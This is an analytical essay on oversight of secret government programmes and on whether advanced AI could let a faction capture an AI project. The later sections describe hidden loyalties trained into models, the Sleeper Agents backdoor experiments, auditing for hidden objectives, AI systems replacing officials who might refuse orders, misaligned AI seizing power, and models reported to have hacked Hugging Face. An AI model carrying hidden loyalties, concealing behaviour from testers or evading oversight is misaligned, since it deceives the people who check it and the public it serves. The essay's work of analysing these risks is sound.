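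Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January. They will be able to run every committee and issue subpoenas without Republican help. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need four Republican senators to pass one. Overriding a veto will take at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The elections have therefore increased Congress's power to investigate much more than its power to prohibit.

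The annual defence bill is the main exception, because Congress has passed one every year for decades and presidents rarely want to lose it. In 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's support, got a measure on chip sales removed from it. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that on 3 December this year Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed to include three measures restricting sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. The bill still had to pass both chambers. About five weeks of public scandal over Nvidia had helped the chip measures, but a secret programme would cause no scandal until somebody exposed it.

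### Who can sue over a secret project?

Courts hear only people with a concrete injury of their own. Anthropic qualified easily because it was losing customers after the Pentagon excluded it, but people outside a secret project usually don't qualify. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that William Richardson, a taxpayer who wanted the government to publish the CIA's accounts, could not sue because every other taxpayer had the same complaint.

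Secrecy can also keep people from showing that they were harmed. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a law that let the NSA collect foreigners' communications, fearing that the agency would pick up their own calls to people abroad. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that they couldn't sue because they were only guessing that this would happen. Any proof would have been in the government's files. If the NSA used a secretly trained model to search Americans' messages, a challenge would probably fail for the same reason until a leak or a criminal trial exposed the practice. Individual members of Congress can rarely sue either. In 1997 the Court ruled that six of them could not challenge a law in court just because they had voted against it and lost.

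Judges who do hear a case tend to defer to the executive on national security. They usually cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which a man lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance. The Court ruled that a review board could not second-guess the denial. It added that courts hold back in such matters unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise, so Congress can write closer review into a law.

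Congress has sometimes made oversight harder. The 2010 supply-chain law lets the defence secretary limit what he discloses about an exclusion, and when he does, no bidder can protest it in court. Hegseth announced his measures against Anthropic on social media, which gave Judge Lin plenty of evidence about his motives, though the D.C. Circuit later deferred to him on the other designation. A secretary who excluded a laboratory quietly would leave a judge much less evidence.

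### When the evidence is a state secret

The government can also keep evidence out of a trial by invoking the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court set the privilege's modern terms in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In 1948, a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia on a flight to test secret electronic equipment, killing three civilian engineers among others. The engineers' widows sued and asked for the accident report, but the Air Force refused to produce it.

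The Court sided with the Air Force. The head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter, and a judge must then decide whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military secrets. The judge does not always have to look at the evidence first, and in this case no judge did.

The daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report in 2000. It described poor maintenance and an engine fire, and contained little about the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005, reasoning that even details about how a B-29 worked might have been sensitive in the early 1950s. That is possible, but similar reasoning would justify withholding almost any document about a frontier model.

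The state secrets privilege can protect a contractor too. Five men who said the CIA had flown them abroad for torture sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary that they accused of arranging the flights. The government joined the case to claim the privilege, and in 2010 an appeals court dismissed the suit 6–5. Someone harmed by a model that a laboratory built for a secret programme could lose a case against the laboratory in the same way.

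The same secrecy can prevent a contractor and the government from settling a dispute. In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft. In January 1991 it cancelled the contract because the work was late and over budget, and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. The companies replied that the government had caused the delays by withholding what it knew about stealth technology, but proving this would have exposed military secrets.

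After 20 years of litigation, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011) that the government couldn't enforce its claim that the companies had failed to perform, because their defence against it could not be tried. The ruling left both sides where they had been on the day the companies sued, so the companies kept the $1.35 billion and the Navy did not have to pay the further $1.2 billion or so that they wanted. The companies settled in 2014 by giving the Navy aircraft and other goods worth about $400 million.

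If a department and a laboratory went to court over a secret model, whichever side held the money when the case began might keep it. A laboratory that had been paid in advance would benefit, but one that had spent its own money on training and planned to bill the department on delivery could lose all of it, even if the government had caused the project's failure.

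## How have small groups in government run secret programmes without the rest of the state?

Congress and the courts can't check a programme they have never heard of, and sometimes most of the executive branch hasn't heard of it either. Small groups of American and British officials have run programmes like this for years. Many of the records are now public, including a memo on how to put off a suspicious congressman and an audit with the number of people who knew about a surveillance programme.

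A president or prime minister usually approved the work. He and a few helpers then avoided asking the other principals, such as the finance minister, the legislature or the Justice Department.

### The bomb in the Army's building budget

President Roosevelt controlled the American atomic bomb project from early on. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, on 9 October 1941 he told Vannevar Bush, his chief scientific adviser, to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production without asking him again. A group of five handled policy: Bush, the chemist James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* records that an official from the Budget Bureau, which drew up the president's spending plans,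 attended the group's meeting that December.

The Army took over construction for the Manhattan Project in 1942 and had to pay for it without telling Congress what it was building. Under Secretary Robert Patterson explained in a *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that the money came from two ordinary parts of the Army's budget, the Corps of Engineers and a fund called "Expediting Production". The project had cost $1.2 billion by February 1945. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* reports that Congress authorised $800 million for it in 1944 through a harmless-looking clause that only eight legislators understood.

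Senator Harry Truman came close to finding out in 1943. His committee investigating waste in war contracts began asking about a huge plant near Pasco, Washington, where the chemical company DuPont was building reactors to make plutonium. On 17 June Stimson telephoned Truman and asked him to leave the plant alone, and Truman agreed. The War Department also refused to let his committee visit the site. The committee could have issued subpoenas or complained in public, but Truman trusted Stimson.

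Some congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project during the war. In February 1944 Stimson, Marshall and Bush told the Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, and the House leaders of both parties about the bomb, and Senate leaders learned of it that June. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later said that congressional leaders had helped to hide the money in spending bills and told other members not to question it, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

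Members of Congress were hearing rumours despite the secrecy, because the project employed about 120,000 people and needed more. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House panel that funded the Army, had heard stories of waste and wanted to inspect the plants. Patterson talked him out of it in early 1944. A year later Engel was very angry that the War Department would not give him any details, so Patterson and Groves went to see him and two of his colleagues. Patterson told them this was the Army's most important project and that he did not know what it was for. If that was true, an official who supervised part of the money was asking Congress for more without knowing the project's purpose. Engel said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

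Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel a rough list of spending on land, roads and housing, expecting that this would satisfy Engel "for the time being". The figures would have been accurate but almost useless to Engel. Patterson also suggested letting congressional leaders choose two senators and two congressmen to tour the main sites. In May a few members of the House, including Engel, visited the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

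DuPont, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman built or ran the largest plants. Their senior managers knew more about the project than nearly anyone in Congress, though most of their workers did not know what they were making. DuPont charged a fee of one dollar, and the government agreed to cover its risks. To reassure Engel, Patterson told him that the country's most capable industrial firms were in charge.

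Roosevelt did not brief Truman on the atomic bomb even after Truman became vice president in January 1945, although the previous vice president, Wallace, had helped set policy for it. Truman got his first full briefing on 25 April, about two weeks after Roosevelt's death made him president.

The secrecy ended when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. The next year, Congress passed a law that moved the weapons programme from the Army to a civilian commission. By then the project had already failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union. An internal Army history from 1944 claimed that investigators had stopped the spies, but *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) notes that this was wrong. Klaus Fuchs and others were passing designs to Moscow, so Soviet intelligence knew far more about the bomb than Congressman Engel did.

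### Six British ministers

Winston Churchill kept Britain's wartime bomb project from his Cabinet. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* notes that no Cabinet or Cabinet committee took part in nuclear decisions until Clement Attlee became prime minister in July 1945. Churchill also kept Parliament from seeing his 1943 agreement with Roosevelt on sharing atomic work, and later told the Commons that it concerned "a most secret matter" (Hansard, 1954).

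Attlee brought in a few more people by setting up a ministerial committee on atomic matters, known as GEN 75. On 25 October 1946 two of its members, the chancellor, Hugh Dalton, and Stafford Cripps, who ran the Board of Trade, objected to building a uranium enrichment plant. They argued that the economy could not afford the £30–40 million it would cost over five years. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, wanted a bomb with a Union Jack on it and won the argument, according to a British Academy chronology.

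On 8 January 1947 Attlee asked a new committee, GEN 163, to decide whether to develop an atomic bomb. The committee never met again. Its members were Attlee and five other ministers, but not Dalton or Cripps. *What's the Context?* (2022), on the British government's history blog, says it was "no coincidence" that the spending ministers were absent.

Attlee later explained that he did not trust some of his ministers with secrets like this. That may be why he avoided the full Cabinet, but it doesn't easily explain why he left out Dalton and Cripps, who had argued about uranium plants in the earlier committee and already knew most of the secret. He more likely left them out because they opposed the cost.

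The ministers agreed to do the work under special secrecy arrangements instead of through the usual channels. William Penney, the physicist who would lead it, did not learn of the decision until May, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. His team worked inside an existing armaments department under the name High Explosive Research. Private firms had a smaller role than in America. An executive from the chemical company ICI had run the wartime project, but after the war the Ministry of Supply ran the factories itself and bought components and construction from industry.

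Attlee had given Parliament a partial figure in November 1945. He said that the research station at Harwell would cost about £1 million to build and £500,000 a year to run, and that other developments would probably need substantial spending (Hansard, 1945). On 12 May 1947, four months after the secret decision, Mr Tolley, the MP who had asked the original question, asked how the research was going, how many people worked on it and what it had cost. A minister replied that answering would not be in the public interest (Hansard, 1947).

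Exactly a year later the defence minister, A. V. Alexander, told the Commons that Britain was developing atomic weapons, but he did not say how much they cost. After returning to office in 1951, Churchill said he was astonished that Attlee's government had spent about £100 million without Parliament noticing.

MPs still disagreed about this after Britain tested its bomb in October 1952. According to Hansard (1952), Sir Herbert Williams said that the Ministry of Supply's published estimates for that year contained exactly £100 million and that any member could have found it. Norman Smith defended the spending and how the ministry had presented it. Williams had a point, but an MP who found the figure would probably not have known how much of it was for a bomb.

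Later governments sometimes involved more people. Churchill put the decision to build a hydrogen bomb to the full Cabinet in 1954 and announced it the following year. But in the 1970s Conservative and Labour governments spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a secret improvement to Britain's Polaris missiles, and Parliament did not learn the cost until January 1980.

### One lawyer for the surveillance programme

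After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the White House asked the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, what the agency could do with more legal power. The main obstacle was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which requires approval from a special court before the government wiretaps people inside the United States for foreign intelligence. On 4 October President Bush authorised the NSA to act without the court's approval. The agency could listen to calls and read emails if one party was a suspected terrorist, and collect bulk records of who had contacted whom.

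Two official accounts describe the President's Surveillance Program. The inspectors general of five agencies published one, the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009). The other is a secret working draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), which Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked four years later.

David Addington, Vice President Cheney's lawyer, drafted Bush's order. Hayden advised him and brought in nobody else from the NSA. Attorney General John Ashcroft first learned of the programme on the day he certified that it was legal.

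By January 2007, 3,033 people had been cleared for the programme, according to the NSA's draft, including 1,936 at the NSA, 467 at the FBI and 460 at the CIA. But Bush personally decided who outside the staff running it could know. Until May 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer who knew about it in the Justice Department office that advises the government on the law. His boss did not know that Yoo was writing opinions on it, and the White House turned down Ashcroft's request to include his deputy. The Pentagon had only five cleared people outside the NSA.

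The White House also withheld Yoo's opinions from the NSA, which relied on them. When the agency's general counsel asked to see one, Addington read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone. The agency's inspector general was not allowed to know about the programme until August 2002, and Addington refused him the legal opinion as well. Staff who approved targets could not read Bush's order, which the inspector general found was a main cause of two early violations. The NSA did not report some incidents to its usual overseers because none of them had the clearance to read the reports.

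The programme was cheap enough to hide easily. It began with $25 million from the director of central intelligence. Over five years it cost about $146 million, which came from extra counterterrorism funding.

### Companies that said yes, and some that didn't

The NSA could not have run the programme without telephone companies. Companies A, B and C, as the agency's inspector general called them, together carried about 81 per cent of international calls to and from the United States. A and B had offered to help before Bush signed anything, and all three agreed within days of the NSA's request. The agency told the companies that taking part was voluntary.

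Other companies were more careful. Company E's chief executive agreed in February 2002 to provide call records for security at the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, but its general counsel eventually decided against it. Company F stayed out because it feared lawsuits, according to the NSA's general counsel. Company G wanted to consult an outside lawyer, but the NSA decided that telling another person was riskier than doing without the company, and stopped seeking its help.

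The NSA sent 147 letters asking five companies for help, telling them that the president had authorised the work and that the attorney general had found it lawful. In 2003 Company C asked for more than these assurances, and Attorney General Ashcroft sent it a letter directing it to comply.

Those letters protected the companies after newspapers exposed the programme and customers sued. In July 2008 Congress told courts to dismiss such lawsuits if the attorney general certified that a company had received a written request saying that the president had authorised the activity and that it was lawful. A federal judge dismissed dozens of cases against AT&T and other companies on that basis in 2009, and the Supreme Court refused to take up the issue in 2012. So the courts never decided whether the companies had broken the law by helping.

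### The Justice Department refuses

After Yoo left in May 2003, his successors could see his work. Patrick Philbin, who took over the subject, persuaded Addington to give Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the legal office, access to the programme. Philbin and Goldsmith thought that Yoo's opinions ignored an important part of FISA and wrongly described some of what the NSA was doing. They brought in James Comey, the deputy attorney general, who agreed. Ashcroft also agreed, shortly before he went into hospital on 4 March 2004.

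Bush had to renew his order about every 45 days, and the current one expired on 11 March. Comey, acting for Ashcroft, refused to certify the renewal. On 10 March Cheney and other officials briefed eight congressional leaders and invited nobody from the Justice Department. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, recalled that the leaders wanted the programme to continue, but three of them later denied this. That evening Gonzales and the president's chief of staff went to the hospital to get Ashcroft's signature. Ashcroft explained his objections and told them Comey was now in charge.

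Bush renewed the programme the next morning with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's. Comey, Goldsmith and Robert Mueller, the FBI director, each drafted a resignation letter. On 12 March Bush met Comey and Mueller separately. Comey thought the president had not fully understood the department's objections until then, although the White House had known about them for weeks. On 17 March Bush agreed to stop the activities the department considered illegal.

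The practical effect was modest. The NSA's draft shows that the department objected to one of four kinds of collection, the bulk gathering of internet records. The NSA stopped this collection on 26 March, but in July the FISA court gave it back much the same power. The rest of the programme continued, and the public didn't hear about it until *The New York Times* reported it in December 2005. The newspaper had held the story for about a year at the administration's request.

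Congress ordered the inspectors general's review in the same 2008 law that protected the companies. The inspectors general interviewed about 200 people, but Yoo, Ashcroft and Addington did not take part. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that relying on one lawyer had been "extraordinary and inappropriate". The full report went to congressional committees in secret, and the public saw part of it only after *The New York Times* sued, according to the inspector general's office.

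### Iran-Contra

In the 1980s some of President Reagan's staff relied more heavily on private operators to get round a law. In 1984 Congress barred the CIA, the Pentagon and other intelligence bodies from supporting the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the National Security Council staff, claimed that the ban did not cover his office. He used a private network with its own aircraft and Swiss bank accounts, run by Richard Secord, a retired general, and Albert Hakim, a businessman.

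Congress controls public money, so North's network raised funds from other sources. Saudi Arabia gave the Contras $32 million, and the network overcharged Iran for American missiles and sent the Contras some of the profit. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, testified that he had deliberately not told Reagan about the diversion. By his account, no elected official approved it, which makes it a clearer case of a faction at work than the others.

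The secret lasted until October 1986, when Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the network's planes and captured a crew member. A Lebanese magazine exposed the Iranian arms sales a few weeks later. North and Poindexter were convicted, but appeals courts overturned both verdicts because witnesses might have been influenced by testimony the two men had given Congress under immunity.

### How the steps work together

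A small group usually starts with one person's authority and makes everyone else rely on it. Ashcroft's signature reassured Hayden, Ashcroft relied on Yoo's opinion, and the companies relied on letters that cited Ashcroft. For most of the first two years, Yoo was the only Justice Department specialist who had examined the law closely, though it looked as if several people had checked it.

The group then chooses whom to tell. Compartmentation lets it do this without breaking any rules, because the same list that keeps out spies can keep out critics. Asking whether the excluded people could have been trusted with the secret helps show which purpose the list served. Ashcroft's deputy and Dalton probably could have been, and their jobs most obviously gave them reasons to object.

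The group must then find money. The Army hid a very expensive project inside accounts that Congress expected to be large during a war, while the NSA's programme was small enough to hide in emergency funds. North had neither option and turned to foreign governments and private accounts. This was riskier because it bypassed Congress's control of spending entirely and depended on people who had their own reasons to talk.

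Telling a few outsiders can also protect the group, even when those outsiders have heard only one side. In 1944 congressional leaders who knew about the bomb discouraged other members from asking questions. Sixty years later Hayden gave the support of the leaders at the 10 March briefing as one reason for continuing without the attorney general's signature. Those leaders had heard from the White House and the intelligence agencies, but not from the lawyers who thought part of the programme was illegal.

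Private companies supply what the group lacks, such as factories or access to telephone cables, but they may be harder to control than officials because they can refuse and usually want written protection before they agree. The NSA's careful letters to the companies helped them in court but also left investigators a good record.

### Did they need the secrecy?

Defenders of these programmes have a strong case on some points. Groves wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the bomb should help win the war sooner and save American lives. An open debate in Congress could have told Germany and Japan what the Army was building. In 1947, before NATO existed, the United States had just cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain. Attlee's bomb would take years to build, and waiting to start would have left Britain without one for longer.

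The NSA also had a real problem with FISA, because ordinary applications took four to six weeks to produce any data and even emergency requests took a day or more. When the court took over oversight of the programme's foreign targets in 2007, the number the NSA was monitoring fell from about 11,000 to 3,000. Congress then changed the law and gave the government broader powers than Bush had claimed for the part of the programme he had acknowledged.

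Defenders can also say that elected leaders were in charge. Roosevelt, Attlee and Bush made the main decisions, and some members of Congress knew in both American cases. Hayden recalled that nobody he briefed in Congress ever told the NSA to stop. This defence is stronger for Roosevelt and Attlee than for Bush, because they were not overriding a law that specifically limited what they were doing.

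The need for secrecy justifies hiding a programme from enemies, and sometimes from the public, but not from officials who already handle equally sensitive secrets. Showing the legal opinion to its own inspector general would not have slowed the NSA. It also isn't clear that Bush had to go around Congress, since he could have asked for a new law in 2001. On 20 September that year, the NSA's general counsel asked Gonzales about a proposal to amend FISA, and the inspector general found no reply.

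The results were also less impressive than the defence implies. Most intelligence officials struggled to name a specific success that came directly from the surveillance programme, although many thought it was useful. Nancy Pelosi, one of the first four members of Congress to hear about it, said in 2009 that no president should be able to operate outside the law (Speaker Pelosi's office's *IGs Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program*).

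### Why dissent sometimes worked

Most secret programmes came to light through events their managers could not control, such as a plane crash or a newspaper story. Dissent inside the government mattered most in 2004, under unusual circumstances. Yoo's departure brought in two lawyers who had no reason to defend his opinions. The renewal every 45 days gave them a chance to refuse, and the White House wanted the attorney general's signature even though the law did not require it. Bush was also running for re-election, and would have had trouble explaining it if the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI had all resigned.

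Dalton and Cripps had none of these advantages. They lost an argument in one committee, and Attlee took the next decision in another, without them. Engel's only leverage was a threat to embarrass the Army, which got him a tour of Oak Ridge a few months before the plants' purpose became public.

Publicity also changed what the companies were willing to do. After the newspaper story in December 2005, one of them told the NSA that it wanted a court order, not just a request from the president, to keep handing over telephone records. The FISA court issued the order in May 2006. It let the NSA keep collecting the records but limited how many people could see them and made the agency report more to the Justice Department.

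## Does advanced AI make it easier for a faction to capture the project?

The people who ran the NSA's secret surveillance programme after 2001 needed telephone companies, a large staff and a lawyer to approve it. An AI system that could do the work of the engineers, analysts and lawyers would leave a faction with fewer people to win over, and fewer who might object later.

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, makes a detailed case for this worry. It is about a small group using AI to seize a whole country, a much larger aim than capturing an AI project, though such a group would probably want the project first. The argument concerns future AI that outperforms top human experts at the skills useful for taking power, including weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

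### How a few people might do without everyone else

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson first explains how people stage coups without AI. Plotters rarely command enough troops to defeat the rest of the army. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers want to avoid a civil war and will join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, often by taking over the radio station. The bluff fails if enough people refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, the Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev gave up after three days, partly because commanders of the KGB's Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament.

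Officials can refuse too. In September 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's White House counsel, gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service, Johnnie Walters, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in his safe.

Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI could end this dependence on other people. If AI systems that obey one leader replace soldiers and officials, nobody like Walters is left to say no. The leader could do this openly, justifying each replacement as a way to save money or respond faster. The people who might have refused an illegal order would be gone before he gave one.

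A plot is less likely to be reported if it needs fewer people. If it needs 50 officials, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it to a newspaper or a committee, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will. If AI does the work of 45 of them, the chance falls to 23 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented and may be too high for people who see only part of a scheme, since the NSA's programme involved far more than 50 people and stayed out of the newspapers for four years.

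Someone who controls a model's training, such as a laboratory's chief executive, could also give it a hidden loyalty by teaching it to behave normally in tests and serve him later. The government would then install the model in its networks, and perhaps in its weapons, believing that it worked for the state. If AI systems did most of the building of the next model, the model could pass this loyalty on to its successor while few humans were checking.

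Finally, the leaders of a project could keep the best systems to themselves. They would have the equivalent of a huge staff of hackers, strategists and weapons designers that nobody else could hire. Davidson and his co-authors expect this advantage to grow if AI speeds up AI research. For example, if a laboratory is three months ahead of its closest rival and research becomes five times faster at both, its three-month lead would equal 15 months of progress at the old pace.

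### Which steps need a central project?

A president who wants officials loyal only to him can get them without a single national AI project, by buying models from several companies or using an open-weight one that no company can withdraw. Competition between companies may help him, since he can drop one that objects, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. A central project would help him more, because the people who train the models would also work for him.

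A private chief executive could also build hidden loyalty into a model, but a central government project would spread the damage further. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns that one model deployed across many agencies could make harmful decisions on a large scale, and that overseers who each watch one office might struggle to keep up. As long as agencies use models from several laboratories, a tampered model reaches only some of them.

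Of all the steps, exclusive access depends most on centralisation. If several laboratories are within a few months of each other, nobody has the best capabilities alone for long unless research speeds up a great deal. Merging the laboratories would remove the competitors. The government can create exclusive access without a merger by classifying a model or limiting who may use it.

### AI as an instrument of the president

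Some of the argument about factions applies to a president acting openly. In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work at the Justice Department, discusses the theory that the Constitution gives the president complete control of the executive branch. Rozenshtein thinks the real limit on that control has always been practical, because one person can't supervise some 400 agencies and nearly three million employees. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to being obeyed, would give orders as president and "nothing will happen".

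Rozenshtein describes how AI could remove that limit. The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and install it throughout the government. The model would check memos and recommendations against the president's likely views, including on subjects he had never thought about, such as permits to build on wetlands. Officials would occasionally show him a sample of its decisions and correct any mistakes. Rozenshtein estimates that even the most diligent presidents have had time for only 20 or 30 major issues, but with the model a president could have a position on everything.

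He describes four other changes that would expand what a president can do: AI-related emergencies that never quite end, automatic enforcement of every law, mass personalised propaganda, and military decisions too fast and secret for anyone to review. In one of his examples, though, Cyber Command's AI detects a foreign probe of the electricity grid and disables the attacker's military networks within three minutes, and the president learns about it only at breakfast. Here AI has made the executive branch more powerful, but the power belongs to whoever wrote the system's standing instructions.

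DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, replies in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that the greater risk is a single model that advises the president. This model would gather information from across the government and recommend what to do. Most rules on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president does not have to follow. DiNapoli worries that the model might tell the president what he wants to hear.

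A faction could also exploit a model used by the president. David Addington, Vice President Cheney's lawyer, influenced the surveillance programme partly by deciding who could read the legal opinions behind it. An aide who chose what the president's model could read would have similar influence, and the president might not notice what was missing.

A president who controls the executive branch more closely has not captured it, since voters elected him to run it. Bullock and colleagues list real benefits from capable AI in government, including cheaper services and better auditing. They also expect fewer principal-agent problems, because AI systems could reliably convey legislators' intent to the agencies that carry it out. That benefit depends on which principal writes the systems' instructions. If AI officials follow the White House's reading of an act of Congress rather than the act itself,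 they strengthen the president instead of Congress.

The president's group has captured the project when Congress and the courts can no longer see or stop what it is doing. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, give several reasons to expect this. By default, AI systems will obey their users and keep their users' secrets. They don't fear prosecution under the next president, as officials may, and they don't go to the press. They may also act before a judge can intervene. Congress could use AI too, but its members would have to agree first.

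Jack Goldsmith called Rozenshtein's thesis "really interesting" when the two discussed it for the newsletter Executive Functions. Goldsmith's own objections helped force changes to the NSA's programme in 2004, after he read the same file as his predecessor and reached a different view. That kind of disagreement might disappear if AI models did the review, because a second copy of a model with the same instructions would probably agree with the first.

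### What had happened by the end of 2026

The government uses a lot of AI, but there is little public evidence that AI is replacing the kind of official who might refuse an order. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, the federal inventory of April 2026 listed 3,611 uses, and agencies had deployed or were testing 1,818 of them. The count doesn't distinguish a translation tool from a system that makes decisions. Bullock and colleagues found that most uses in an earlier inventory produced data, simplified it or supported human decisions, and that the inventory included no agents able to do varied work on their own. In May 2026 O'Keefe and colleagues thought that AI had not yet fundamentally transformed the executive branch.

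Some technical work already needs far fewer people. Rozenshtein says that with Project Maven, a Pentagon system that analyses video and other images, 20 people can do what used to take 2,000. That is one task, and a general still needs other people to act on the results. In October 2025 Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that AI generated nearly half of Google's code and that engineers reviewed it. The share is probably higher now. The review matters more than the share for the risk of hidden loyalties, because a laboratory that stopped checking its models' work would lose its best chance of noticing anything planted in it.

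AI is also slow to change how an office works. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently, because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

The best evidence for Rozenshtein's claim about presidential control comes from early 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, used Meta's AI model Llama 2 to sort replies to an email offering federal employees a way to resign. It later asked employees to list their weekly accomplishments and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein infers that the same tools could judge loyalty. They probably could, but running an agency according to the president's wishes would take much more than sorting resignations. His stronger point is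 that Meta had published the model's weights, so it could not have stopped DOGE from using it, whereas Anthropic could at least refuse to sign a contract.

Since that lecture, *Trump v. Slaughter* has strengthened the president's power to dismiss officials. According to Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026), dismissal is only one part of the broader question of his right to direct officials, and scholars have examined the rest much less. An AI model that applied his instructions in every office would make that question more urgent.

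Researchers have shown that a model can hide harmful behaviour from its testers. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. One method, which trained the models on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour, made them better at concealing it. A hidden trigger is much simpler than secret loyalty to a person, which would require a model to work out what that person wanted in new situations.

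Auditors can detect a model's hidden aim if they have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model they had trained to have a hidden aim. Three teams found the aim. The fourth, which could not see the model's weights or training data, did not. A government tester who can only send questions to a laboratory's model is in roughly the same position as the fourth team.

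No public evidence shows that anyone has put a hidden loyalty into a model the government uses. The government's argument that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude treats the laboratory as the faction, but it applies equally to an official who controls the training.

Exclusive access has already existed in a weaker form. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners in April 2026, and the Commerce Department limited Mythos 5 to a list of organisations in June. Both arrangements gave some organisations abilities that most people lacked, but no single official controlled them, and even some NSA staff lost access. Anthropic's own staff had the earliest access, before any agency.

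| Step in the argument | Does it need one central project? | What existed by December 2026 | What is still a projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces officials who might refuse | No | Wide use for analysis and paperwork | Agencies that could carry out an illegal order with hardly any staff |
| Models obey one leader | No | AI sorting federal employees' replies to emails | A model applying the president's views in every office |
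| Models have a hidden loyalty | No, but one shared model would spread it | Hidden triggers in experiments | A model in government use that secretly serves a faction |
| A few people have exclusive access | Mostly | Models limited to selected agencies and firms | A group whose lead lasts long enough to take power |

### Rival models and reluctant soldiers

The most common objection to the coup argument is that a faction would not be the only one with powerful AI. Several American laboratories have strong models, and so do the Pentagon and the NSA. A laboratory chief who tried to use his best model against the government would face defenders with similar tools.

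That protection is weaker against the president, because the heads of the rival agencies all work for him, and he has already dismissed one NSA director. Rival laboratories are harder for him to control, but compartmentation could keep them from noticing that something was wrong. A comparable model is also of limited use without comparable computing power, which the president in AI 2027 takes from the rival companies.

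Giving strong models to many more people would make it harder for one group to dominate, but if private groups have too much AI, the state may be too weak to enforce its laws. Bullock and colleagues borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only while the state and society are roughly balanced. By the same reasoning, a state that has most of the AI may become despotic.

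Another objection is that using force still takes people. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops, and no country has replaced its infantry with robots. A model may find a target or write an order, but someone still has to arrest a senator or guard a television station. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could stage an AI-enabled coup in the next few years, but it's less reassuring in the long run. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) traces many political rights to states' need for citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does that work, governments will have less reason to listen to citizens, even if nobody stages a coup.

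Soldiers matter much less in capturing a project than in a coup. A faction would need control over the laboratory's contract, the access list and the data centre, all of which civilians can arrange. If Singh is right about coups, a faction with an AI project might not need many soldiers for a coup either, as long as most of the army thought the faction had already won. AI could help create that belief by spreading false reports or cutting off communications.

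The plotters would also have to trust their AI. A comment on the version of *AI-enabled coups* posted to the forum LessWrong argues that a coup leader would have to rely on AI systems to seize power while having few humans available to control them. That could let misaligned systems, which have aims of their own, take power for themselves. The OpenAI models that hacked into Hugging Face are a warning against assuming that AI systems will obey. This risk might deter a sensible plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead and lose control, which would be worse for everyone else.

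### Who decides what a model refuses?

Today's leading models refuse some requests, so they might also refuse to help a faction. A reliable refusal could be a better safeguard than a conscientious official, because a leader can replace an official but would have to retrain a model. The refusal would also apply wherever the model is used. However, replacing fifty officials with fifty copies of one model, all given the same instructions, would leave roughly one chance that someone will object instead of fifty.

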